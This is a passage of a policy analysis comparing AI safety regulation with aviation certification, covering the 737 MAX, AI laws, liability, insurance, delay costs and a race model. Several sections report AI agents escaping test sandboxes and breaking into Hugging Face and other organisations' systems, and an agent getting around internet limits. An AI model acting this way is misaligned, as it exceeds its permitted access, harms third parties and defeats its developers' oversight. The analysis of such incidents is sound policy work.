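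Competing aircraft makers must meet nearly the same safety requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a very similar rule on failure conditions and accepts the same software guidance under the name ED-12C. Approval in one market also isn't enough for another. China certified COMAC's C919 airliner in 2022, but that didn't allow European or American airlines to fly it. Airbus therefore can't undercut Boeing by skipping the tests, and both can recover much of the cost in their prices.

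### How IEC 61508 binds

IEC 61508 seldom has the force of law in itself, but contracts often make it binding. An oil company might order a shutdown system rated SIL 3 and require a certificate from a private assessor. A supplier without the certificate loses the order, though it can still sell to customers who don't require one.

Sector rules can also push companies to follow safety standards. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires operators of hazardous chemical processes to document that their equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and it has accepted that the process industry's own standard for safety systems qualifies. In Britain, employers have a general duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive treats IEC 61508 as good practice, so an employer that ignores it may have to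 show that its own approach was just as good. Operators of the most hazardous British chemical sites must also send regulators a safety report before they start up, which is closer to the aviation system. But that check applies to a whole site, and a maker of control software can sell its product without such a check.

The threshold under IEC 61508 varies with the customer and the industry, but a buyer can write "SIL 3" in a contract and expect the supplier to know what evidence that requires. Buyers of AI models have no equivalent grade. ISO/IEC 42001, for which Anthropic holds a certificate, covers how an organisation manages AI but doesn't rate the safety of a particular model.

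### The 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in August 2011, nine months after Airbus launched the competing A320neo. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in those conditions. On each flight, MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

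Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that depended on one sensor. During development, Boeing also raised the limit on each MCAS movement of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA engineers assessing the aircraft didn't know about the change.

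MCAS did what its requirements specified, so more testing against them would not have prevented the crashes. Verification failed elsewhere on the aircraft, however. A warning that the two sensors disagreed should have been standard, but in 2017 Boeing's engineers discovered that it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing decided to leave the fix for a later software update.

Delegation made these mistakes harder to catch. By late 2016 the FAA had left most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing's own unit. A House of Representatives committee reported that 39% of respondents to a 2016 Boeing survey about delegated certification work perceived undue pressure. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX, which gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a minor change. In the cost model, D(s) influenced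 the people who judged whether the evidence had reached E.

The FAA could still ground the aircraft, and did so for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA approval over the staff that manufacturers choose for these units and prohibited managers from interfering with them. The case shows that a formal approval requirement does not guarantee independent checking. It is weaker evidence against the requirement itself, since the people at Boeing who gave in to pressure would presumably have faced at least as much without an FAA.

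### What AI developers must show

Frontier AI developers have written their own thresholds. METR found that nine of the twelve company policies include conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. The company that wants to sell the model judges whether the conditions apply and can rewrite them.

The EU's AI Act goes further than a voluntary policy by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks (large-scale harms, for example to public safety), report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies can sign a more detailed code of practice to show compliance. One measure that METR quotes requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time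 of release, but they can release the model before the office accepts the report. The Act requires conformity assessment before sale for certain high-risk uses of AI, so European lawmakers could have written the same requirement for general-purpose models but chose not to.

The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a model. Because the cap depends on the previous year's turnover, it is low relative to a fast-growing company's current revenue. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.6 billion in 2025, so the largest fine it could have faced in 2026 was about $140 million, or roughly a day and a half of its revenue in the first half of that year. The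 power to demand a model's withdrawal is probably the greater threat.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and a transparency report with each new model. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The two states' requirements for frameworks and reports are nearly identical. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical, but California asks how a developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

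New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows a developer to publish its report "before, or concurrently with," deployment, so a company could release a model and the evidence about it at the same time. A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. That statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so a developer could meet this requirement without having tested anything.

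The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul first signed, in December 2025, came closer to a real restriction. It banned a large developer from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It did not require any authority to accept evidence of safety before deployment. Hochul objected that the bill lacked specificity, and amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced that version, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators had already removed a requirement to hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

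Under the final law, New York's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. A company that wrote a strict threshold could therefore face a penalty that a company with a vague one would avoid. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At its rate of revenue in early 2026, Anthropic would take in those amounts in about 16 and 48 minutes. A developer can change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

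New York is at least preparing to check companies' compliance. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits of compliance from 2028. An audit can reveal that a company broke its promises, but the model may already have been on sale for months.

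At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check its controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord isn't legally enforceable and that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing.

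A separate programme, set up under an executive order of June 2026, lets the government test models before release. It is the closest American counterpart to an aircraft review in timing, but Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* describes serious weaknesses. Participation is nominally voluntary, the White House hasn't published the rules, and the terms that determine which models qualify reportedly lack clear definitions. Early reports also said the programme exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Outsiders can't tell what test result, if any, would lead the government to object.

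| Regime | What the developer must do | Does release wait for someone to accept the evidence? | What can happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft type certificate | Show that the design meets every rule in the certification basis | Yes | Grounding |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | No | Fines, restriction or withdrawal |
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents within 15 days | No | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
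| New York RAISE Act | Publish similar documents, register, report incidents within 72 hours | No, although registration must come first | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Meet duties similar to California's | No | Independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, outside evaluation and board oversight | No | No legal penalty |

### Proposals to block a release

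Several federal proposals would let the government block AI models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the most similar to aviation certification. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, a new federal department would inspect powerful models, and companies would need its approval before deployment. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, so its prospects depend on much more than the case for requiring approval of ordinary models.

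Under other proposals, developers could release a model unless the government stopped them. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from June 2026, would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Anthropic has circulated a narrower bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to halt a model. It could seek one only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more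 than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

An aircraft manufacturer must show that its design meets the rules before the aircraft can enter service, whereas under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's bill, the government would have to show that a model is dangerous. If the evidence were weak, the model would stay on sale. A developer would therefore gain little by spending more to produce evidence, and in the worst case might prefer not to run a test whose result the government could use against it. Anthropic's bill partly addresses this by requiring companies to test for serious risks and having registered outside evaluators review them.

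Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, which improves the chances of some federal rule. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build new models. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, while the Senate draft and Anthropic's bill would override more. President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, so the state laws may remain the main American requirements for some time.

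### The argument over approval before release

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, calls a regulator of this kind "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. He predicts that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the United States would be at a disadvantage against China. He also accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that restaurants and carmakers face safety rules and still compete. San Francisco, for example, has more than 3,000 restaurants.

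Aviation is a better comparison than restaurants, where a kitchen inspection doesn't delay each new dish, and it offers evidence for both sides. Airlines carried roughly 300 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, so an industry can grow enormously under strict approval rules. But two companies build most large airliners, and their designs change slowly. Approval rules encourage slow change, because amending an old certificate is usually cheaper than earning a new one. The 737 MAX, for example, flew under an amendment to a certificate from 1967.

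An AI developer would have a similar reason to present a new model as a small update. The RAISE Act makes this possible because each large developer's own framework explains how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. If models needed approval before sale, a regulator would have to make that decision itself.

Queues are a real risk, but they depend partly on funding. American drug makers have paid fees since 1992 that help the Food and Drug Administration hire reviewers and meet deadlines, and New York will charge large AI developers for the cost of its oversight office. More money wouldn't remove all the delay. Ferreira and colleagues note that even carmakers might find aerospace certification too slow, and AI developers release products far more often than carmakers do.

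The worry about incumbents is weaker for rules that apply only to the largest companies. In the post that prompted Sacks's remarks, Amodei noted that many of the rules Anthropic favours exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, and both California and New York have a revenue threshold. A start-up that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to test it, although it may have fewer lawyers to deal with the regulator. As for China, Kahn notes that its rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than American ones. Companies there must also register a public chatbot with the authorities before launch, after tests that deal largely with political and illegal content rather than catastrophic risk.

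A harder objection to answer is that the tests are immature. A regulator can't enforce E without an agreed way to measure e(s). Common Criteria, for example, tells evaluators to decide whether a design is "an accurate and complete instantiation" of its security requirements. Ferreira and colleagues think this leaves much room for interpretation, and a phrase like "acceptably safe model" would leave a good deal more. A regulator might also keep the same tests for too long. DO-178C replaced DO-178B only after 19 years, while an AI test can become useless within months.

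Regulators could start with things they already know how to check, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether outsiders could repeat them, and whether its shutdown system works. Even this modest threshold would change incentives, because a company that skipped the work would lose sales instead of paying a small fine.

Approval before sale would also miss harm that happens earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, when there was no sale for a regulator to block. Aviation regulators require a prototype to have an experimental certificate, which limits where it may fly and who may be on board. New York requires AI developers to provide summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The federal testing programme could even make internal risks worse, because companies are reportedly not allowed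 to let employees use a model once they have given it to the government. They might keep using an earlier, less safe version while they wait.

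## Who pays when the system fails

No approval rule covered the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a host for AI models and datasets, so OpenAI's financial reason to prevent the attack was whatever it stood to lose afterwards. In the cost model, that expected loss is q · min(L, A), where q is the chance that the firm has to pay, L is the harm and A is the firm's assets. An airliner maker has a high q and usually has enough assets to cover the harm, whereas q is probably much lower for an AI developer, and the worst harm could exceed any company's assets.

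### After an air crash

After an airliner accident, investigators usually recover the flight data recorder and the cockpit voice recorder. They also have maintenance records showing who last worked on each part. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents rather than to assign blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board includes engineers from the manufacturer and the airline in its investigations but excludes lawyers and insurers. US law bars the board's conclusion about the probable cause from civil trials. Lawyers can still use the factual findings, so a victim's family rarely has to work out alone what failed.

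An investigation can spread responsibility across several firms. Indonesia's report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS and a faulty sensor that a Florida repair shop had sent out. The FAA revoked the shop's certificate.

Passengers' families can usually recover money without proving that anyone was careless. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline on an international flight is liable for proven damages up to about $200,000 per passenger, regardless of fault. It can avoid liability for damages above that amount only by proving that it wasn't negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. The airline can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and the families can also sue the manufacturer directly over a defective design.

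Insurance makes it likely that an airline can pay for the harm a crash causes. Europe and the United States require airlines to carry liability cover, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the largest airline policies in the low billions of dollars. That is enough for most crashes. A crash that killed 200 people would cause about $2.6 billion of harm, using the US Department of Transportation's value of roughly $13 million per life. But insurers can withdraw cover when a new kind of loss frightens them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they cut airlines' cover for ground damage from war or terrorism to $50 million, and governments had to provide the rest.

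Airlines also put pressure on manufacturers as buyers. They employ pilots and engineers who can judge an aircraft, and a grounded fleet costs them money every day. The Saudi airline flyadeal dropped a provisional order for the 737 MAX in July 2019 and chose Airbus instead. This pressure is limited because there are only two large suppliers and airlines also care about price. In June 2019, while all MAX aircraft were grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent for 200 of them.

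The grounding cost Boeing far more than the criminal penalty did. By January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation to customers and billions more for disrupted production. A year later, it settled a criminal charge for $2.5 billion, made up of a $244 million penalty, $500 million for the families and $1.77 billion for airlines. Valued at $13 million each, the 346 deaths come to about $4.5 billion.

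### Why harm from an AI model is harder to trace

A crashed aircraft has a known manufacturer, but malware may show no sign of which model helped write it. The attacker may have used several models, or one running on a private computer that kept no records. It is even harder to hold a developer liable for small losses spread over many people. If bad advice from a chatbot costs ten million people $50 each, the total is $500 million, but few of them would connect the loss to the chatbot and hardly any would sue alone.

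Even a developer may not know what its models have done. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests, and the incidents went unnoticed for months, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. Anthropic found them only when OpenAI's breach prompted it to review its own tests. The law doesn't always require a company to report what it finds. California's new frontier AI law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

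No public body investigates AI incidents the way the safety board investigates crashes. Anthropic said it planned to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents. That is better than reviewing them alone, but METR takes part by invitation and can't compel a developer to hand over evidence.

### When a customer or an agent does the damage

Developers can be sued in the United States. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says it is almost certain that tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, already covers some harms from frontier models. Courts or legislatures still have to decide which harms.

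Most claims would probably rest on negligence, so the victim would have to show that the developer took less care than it should have. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes two obstacles. An agent may cause harm in a way that was hard to foresee, and a developer can argue that a user who got around its safeguards broke the chain of causation. The paper would allow that defence only for sophisticated attacks, since otherwise a company could build weak safeguards and then blame whoever defeated them. This seems right, because a developer that knows people will try to misuse its model can hardly call a simple attempt unforeseeable.

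Suppose a victim must trace the harm to the model, prove carelessness, and defeat the argument that a user was the real cause, with a 60% chance of succeeding at each step. The chance of succeeding at all three is about 22%. These odds are invented, but they show how q can fall to around one in five even when the victim is more likely than not to succeed at each step.

When an AI agent acts on its own, there is no user to blame, but the developer may not be liable either. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would be liable, according to Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted by AFP in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. The law treats an AI agent very differently, at least for now. Another professor, Ryan Calo, doubts that prosecutors could win a criminal case, because they would have to show that the company was at least reckless.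 He thinks that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent in a civil case, but that later defendants will find it harder to call such an incident unforeseeable.

The law firm Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) expects legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control the system. These organisations could dispute which of them is responsible, especially when one company's agent runs inside another company's software. *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), from the law firm HSF Kramer, finds that the victim's duties are unchanged, including the duty to notify people of a data breach, while the position on the attacker's side is less clear. A victim may therefore have to pay legal costs without knowing whether it can recover them from the company that caused them.

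Weil proposes holding AI companies strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Keepers of wild animals are liable in this way if an animal escapes, however secure its cage was. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites research that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, which is a reason to make them pay for more of the harm. The main objection is that heavy liability can drive useful products off the market. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined aircraft in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. In 1994 Congress barred most suits over small aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna later resumed production.

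### What customers can demand

Large customers can use contracts to make a developer pay. According to Business Today, two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of its large clients had no long-term contract. Clients without one can leave far more easily than an airline can replace its fleet. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without an upper limit.

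Customers with less bargaining power often get contracts that limit the seller's liability. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds that such limits are common among companies selling AI legal services, and that many of these companies are young firms with too little money to pay a large claim anyway.

Buyers mostly care about harm to themselves. An airline loses its own aircraft, crew and passengers in a crash, so its interests are close to those of the people on board. A bank that uses an AI model wants the model to keep the bank's data safe, but has much less reason to pay for a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to make a weapon. Trout (2025) draws a similar distinction and finds market pressure weakest for catastrophes that hurt third parties. Hugging Face was one such third party when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

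### What insurers cover and exclude

Most business insurance policies predate generative AI and don't mention it, so they may cover some of the harm by default. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) gives the example of a logistics platform that fails and disrupts a supply chain, a loss that a cyber or property policy might cover. If the wording is ambiguous, American courts tend to side with the policyholder.

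Insurers are now closing these gaps. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel. The other two each remove part of this cover. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. The exclusion reportedly extends to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

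By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing permits an insurer to use an exclusion, so the number doesn't show how many customers have lost coverage. Some insurers may prefer to charge more for the risk than to exclude it, because a policy that excludes AI is hard to sell to a business that uses AI everywhere.

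Specialist AI insurance policies fill part of the gap. Some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. A strict reading of that exclusion could rule out any frontier model.

The amounts of insurance available to developers also look small. In October 2025, Carrier Management (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone cost $1.5 billion, and Sellers reports that its insurance didn't fully pay for it. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, warns that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Prospectuses list risks exhaustively, but independent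 figures support this warning. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, estimates that no firm can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. He also expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which would leave several of the most feared AI disasters uninsured.

How these exclusions affect safety spending depends on who bears the loss. A rich developer without insurance has more of its own money at stake, so it has more reason to be careful. A small one may go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid, and no insurer will have checked its work beforehand.

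### Why the loss stops at the firm's assets

Shareholders can lose what they invested in a company, but creditors and victims normally can't take their personal assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens a firm's incentive to prevent harm. A firm with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as it would treat one of $30,000, because it loses everything in both cases. It also has less reason to insure, because 70% of the premium for full cover would go toward the $70,000 that it would never have to pay itself.

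Consider an AI developer whose failure would do $100 billion of harm. Let the chance of that failure be p(s) = 0.01 · exp(−s/k), where k is $50 million. The chance is 1% if the firm spends nothing on safety, and each further $50 million cuts it by about 63%. Write X for q · min(L, A). Leaving out the cost of delay, the firm minimises s + p(s) · X, which gives:

(0.01 · X / k) · exp(−s/k) = 1, so s = k · ln(0.01 · X / k)

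If the firm bears the whole $100 billion, the best spending is k · ln(20), or about $150 million. If it can lose at most $50 billion and has to pay one time in five, X falls to $10 billion and the best spending falls to k · ln(2), or about $35 million. The table shows the two effects separately.

| Most the firm can lose | Chance that it has to pay | Best safety spending | Remaining chance of failure |
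|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Certain | $150 million | 0.05% |
| $50 billion | Certain | $115 million | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | One in five | $69 million | 0.25% |
| $50 billion | One in five | $35 million | 0.5% |
| $25 billion | One in five | Nothing | 1% |

Between the first row and the fourth, the firm saves $115 million on safety, while the expected harm to everyone rises from $50 million to $500 million. The last row matches Shavell's result that an injurer with few enough assets takes no care. These figures depend on the invented value of k. If spending were much less effective, even a firm that bore the full loss would spend nothing.

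A negligence rule can do better than strict liability here, because a firm that takes enough care owes nothing. Suppose courts require $150 million of spending on care. Under strict liability, a firm that can lose $50 billion and is certain to pay would spend $115 million on care and expect to pay another $50 million in damages, for a total of $165 million. Under negligence, it would rather spend the $150 million. But if it had to pay damages only one time in five, falling short of the standard would cost it about $85 million in total, so it would choose that instead.

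To find negligence, a court also needs a standard to apply. It can compare an avionics firm's work with DO-178C, but AI developers have no equivalent standard. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that a developer could cite the voluntary guides it followed as evidence that it hadn't been reckless.

Trout (2025) concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a liability of $20 billion, that smaller start-ups probably couldn't, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise more money from investors. His figures are from mid-2025, when he put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion. It had reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments rose from $20.28 billion to $131.7 billion in the first half of 2026. If the firm in the example could lose only its cash, and had to pay one time in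 five, that increase would raise its best spending from nothing to $69 million. Cash understates what is at stake, because shareholders would also lose much of the company's market value.

For the richest developers, a small q probably weakens the incentive more than a small A does, at least for harm up to about $100 billion. Limited assets matter more for start-ups and for disasters too large for anyone to pay for. If a disaster killed nearly everyone, q would be zero because nobody would be left to sue.

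Governments could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, and to weaken it when they can't. An insurer can check that a factory has sprinklers, but would find it much harder to judge whether a developer's training methods make a model safe.

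Trout (2025) proposes limiting compulsory insurance to catastrophes and having a few large developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The American nuclear industry has a related arrangement, in which every reactor operator must contribute if an accident at one reactor costs more than its insurance covers, so operators have a financial reason to care about one another's safety. A mutual would give AI developers the same reason, and their engineers could judge a rival's precautions better than an ordinary insurer could.

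### Did the failures of 2026 raise spending?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 reached some internal datasets and several credentials, according to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models. Its chief executive said the company would not sue "at this time".

OpenAI's expected legal bill was therefore small, yet it accepted stricter controls on its computing infrastructure that would slow research, and it permanently shut down the model involved. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. In September, after another agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused other training and testing that let its most capable models use tools.

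Liability alone can't explain this. OpenAI may have feared for its reputation, its staff's confidence or the laws Congress might pass. Sam Altman also called the breach the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally", a reaction the cost model doesn't include.

Anthropic's best-known response was to move roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That effort began in early April, so the July incidents can't have caused it. Researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped work on most new features. One reason was that Anthropic's Mythos model had become a target for well-resourced attackers. When a model is stolen, the company bears much of the loss itself, so q is already close to one.

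Anthropic responded to the July incidents with pauses and new controls. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. It also built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. By the end of August, it had resumed the hacking tests and most of the paused training.

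These were real sacrifices, but they don't establish that safety's share of staff or compute rose permanently. Most of the reassigned teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. If all 150 engineers spent three months on the effort, they contributed about 38 person-years, or 0.7% of a year's work for a staff of 5,300, Anthropic's size in September. A pause uses even less labour. By delaying capability work, it can raise the safety share for a few weeks without adding any safety researchers.

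Total compute is also growing quickly, so safety's share falls unless safety compute grows as fast. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, which it expects in December 2026.

No published series covers the share both before and after the breach. Anthropic's figure of 6% of R&D compute dates from mid-July, before the company disclosed its own incidents and made most of these changes, so it can serve as a rough baseline. If Anthropic measured a similar week in 2027 and counted the work the same way, the two figures would be the first direct evidence of whether the share had risen.

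## The cost of delay and competition between developers

A developer pays damages only if something goes wrong, but holding back a finished product for more tests costs it money every time. The cost of delay, D(s) in the cost model, depends on how long the product will sell and on what competitors do while it is held back.

### What a month of testing costs

Software in an airliner can earn money for decades. If an aircraft sells evenly for 20 years and a month of extra testing removes one month of sales, the maker loses 1/240 of the product's earnings, or 0.4%. The developer of an AI model that earns money evenly over six months would lose 17% from the same delay.

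Six months is a realistic commercial life for a frontier model. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. The best model may hold its lead for much less time. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 22 September Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, which Zvi thought was clearly the best model available. Yeni Şafak also cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, or about 15% a month.

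The 17% figure overstates the loss, because customers can keep paying for the old model in the meantime. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If a new model brings in 10% more than the old one would have, a month's delay costs $0.56 billion. That is nearly twice the rough estimate of $0.3 billion for the company's safety compute in the first half of 2026. Anthropic would save little by serving fewer customers, since The Indian Express reports that about 80% of its computing commitments can't be cancelled or require payment regardless of use. It could, however, use the idle chips for research.

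How fast customers would leave is less clear. According to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026), 83% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year depended on how much customers used its models, and customers can cut their use at any time. By contrast, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that the cost of switching outlasts leads on benchmarks, which fade within months. Many firms have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems they use to test and release their own software.

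Aircraft makers also face pressure from competitors. An airline that picks a rival's aircraft may keep it for 20 years, which helps explain why Boeing hurried to compete with Airbus's A320neo. But both companies need regulators' approval before they can sell, so neither can gain time by skipping tests.

### Which safety work suffers most

The example in which a failure would do $100 billion of harm left out delay. Suppose now that each dollar of safety spending also costs the firm d dollars in delay. The best spending becomes:

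s = k · ln(0.01 · X / (k · (1 + d)))

The table again assumes that k is $50 million and that the firm is certain to pay for all the harm, so X is $100 billion.

| Delay cost for each dollar of safety spending | Best safety spending | Remaining chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150 million | 0.05% |
| $1 | $115 million | 0.1% |
| $4 | $69 million | 0.25% |
| $19 | Nothing | 1% |

A high enough cost of delay can therefore cancel out even perfect liability. But d varies widely between kinds of safety work. An interpretability project that runs alongside model development doesn't delay the release, so its d is close to zero. The final evaluation can't start until the model exists, and the developer has to wait for the result before releasing it. If a week of testing costs $1 million and delays $130 million of revenue, d is 130. That week would still be worthwhile if each dollar spent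 on testing lowered the chance of failure far more than an ordinary dollar of safety spending does.

Competition probably discourages final testing more than it discourages research. It also gives developers a reason to test early versions, automate the tests, or finish them after release. An avionics firm has less freedom to do this because its evidence has to cover the version that will fly.

### The race model

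*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and m and chooses a safety level z between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability z and otherwise causes a disaster.

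A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − h, where h is the enmity between teams, so a team doesn't mind who wins when h is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when h is 1.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable it or anyone else is. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by m. Winning instead of a rival is worth z · h, so the gain is z · h/m for each unit of safety given up. The loss is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is 1/n. The team stops cutting when the two are equal:

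z · h / m = 1/n, so z = m / (h · n), up to a maximum of 1

Doubling the number of teams or their enmity halves the safety level, unless the teams had reason to be completely safe in the first place. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. In the last case the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, since a comfortable lead leaves room for precautions. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when m is 1:

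| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

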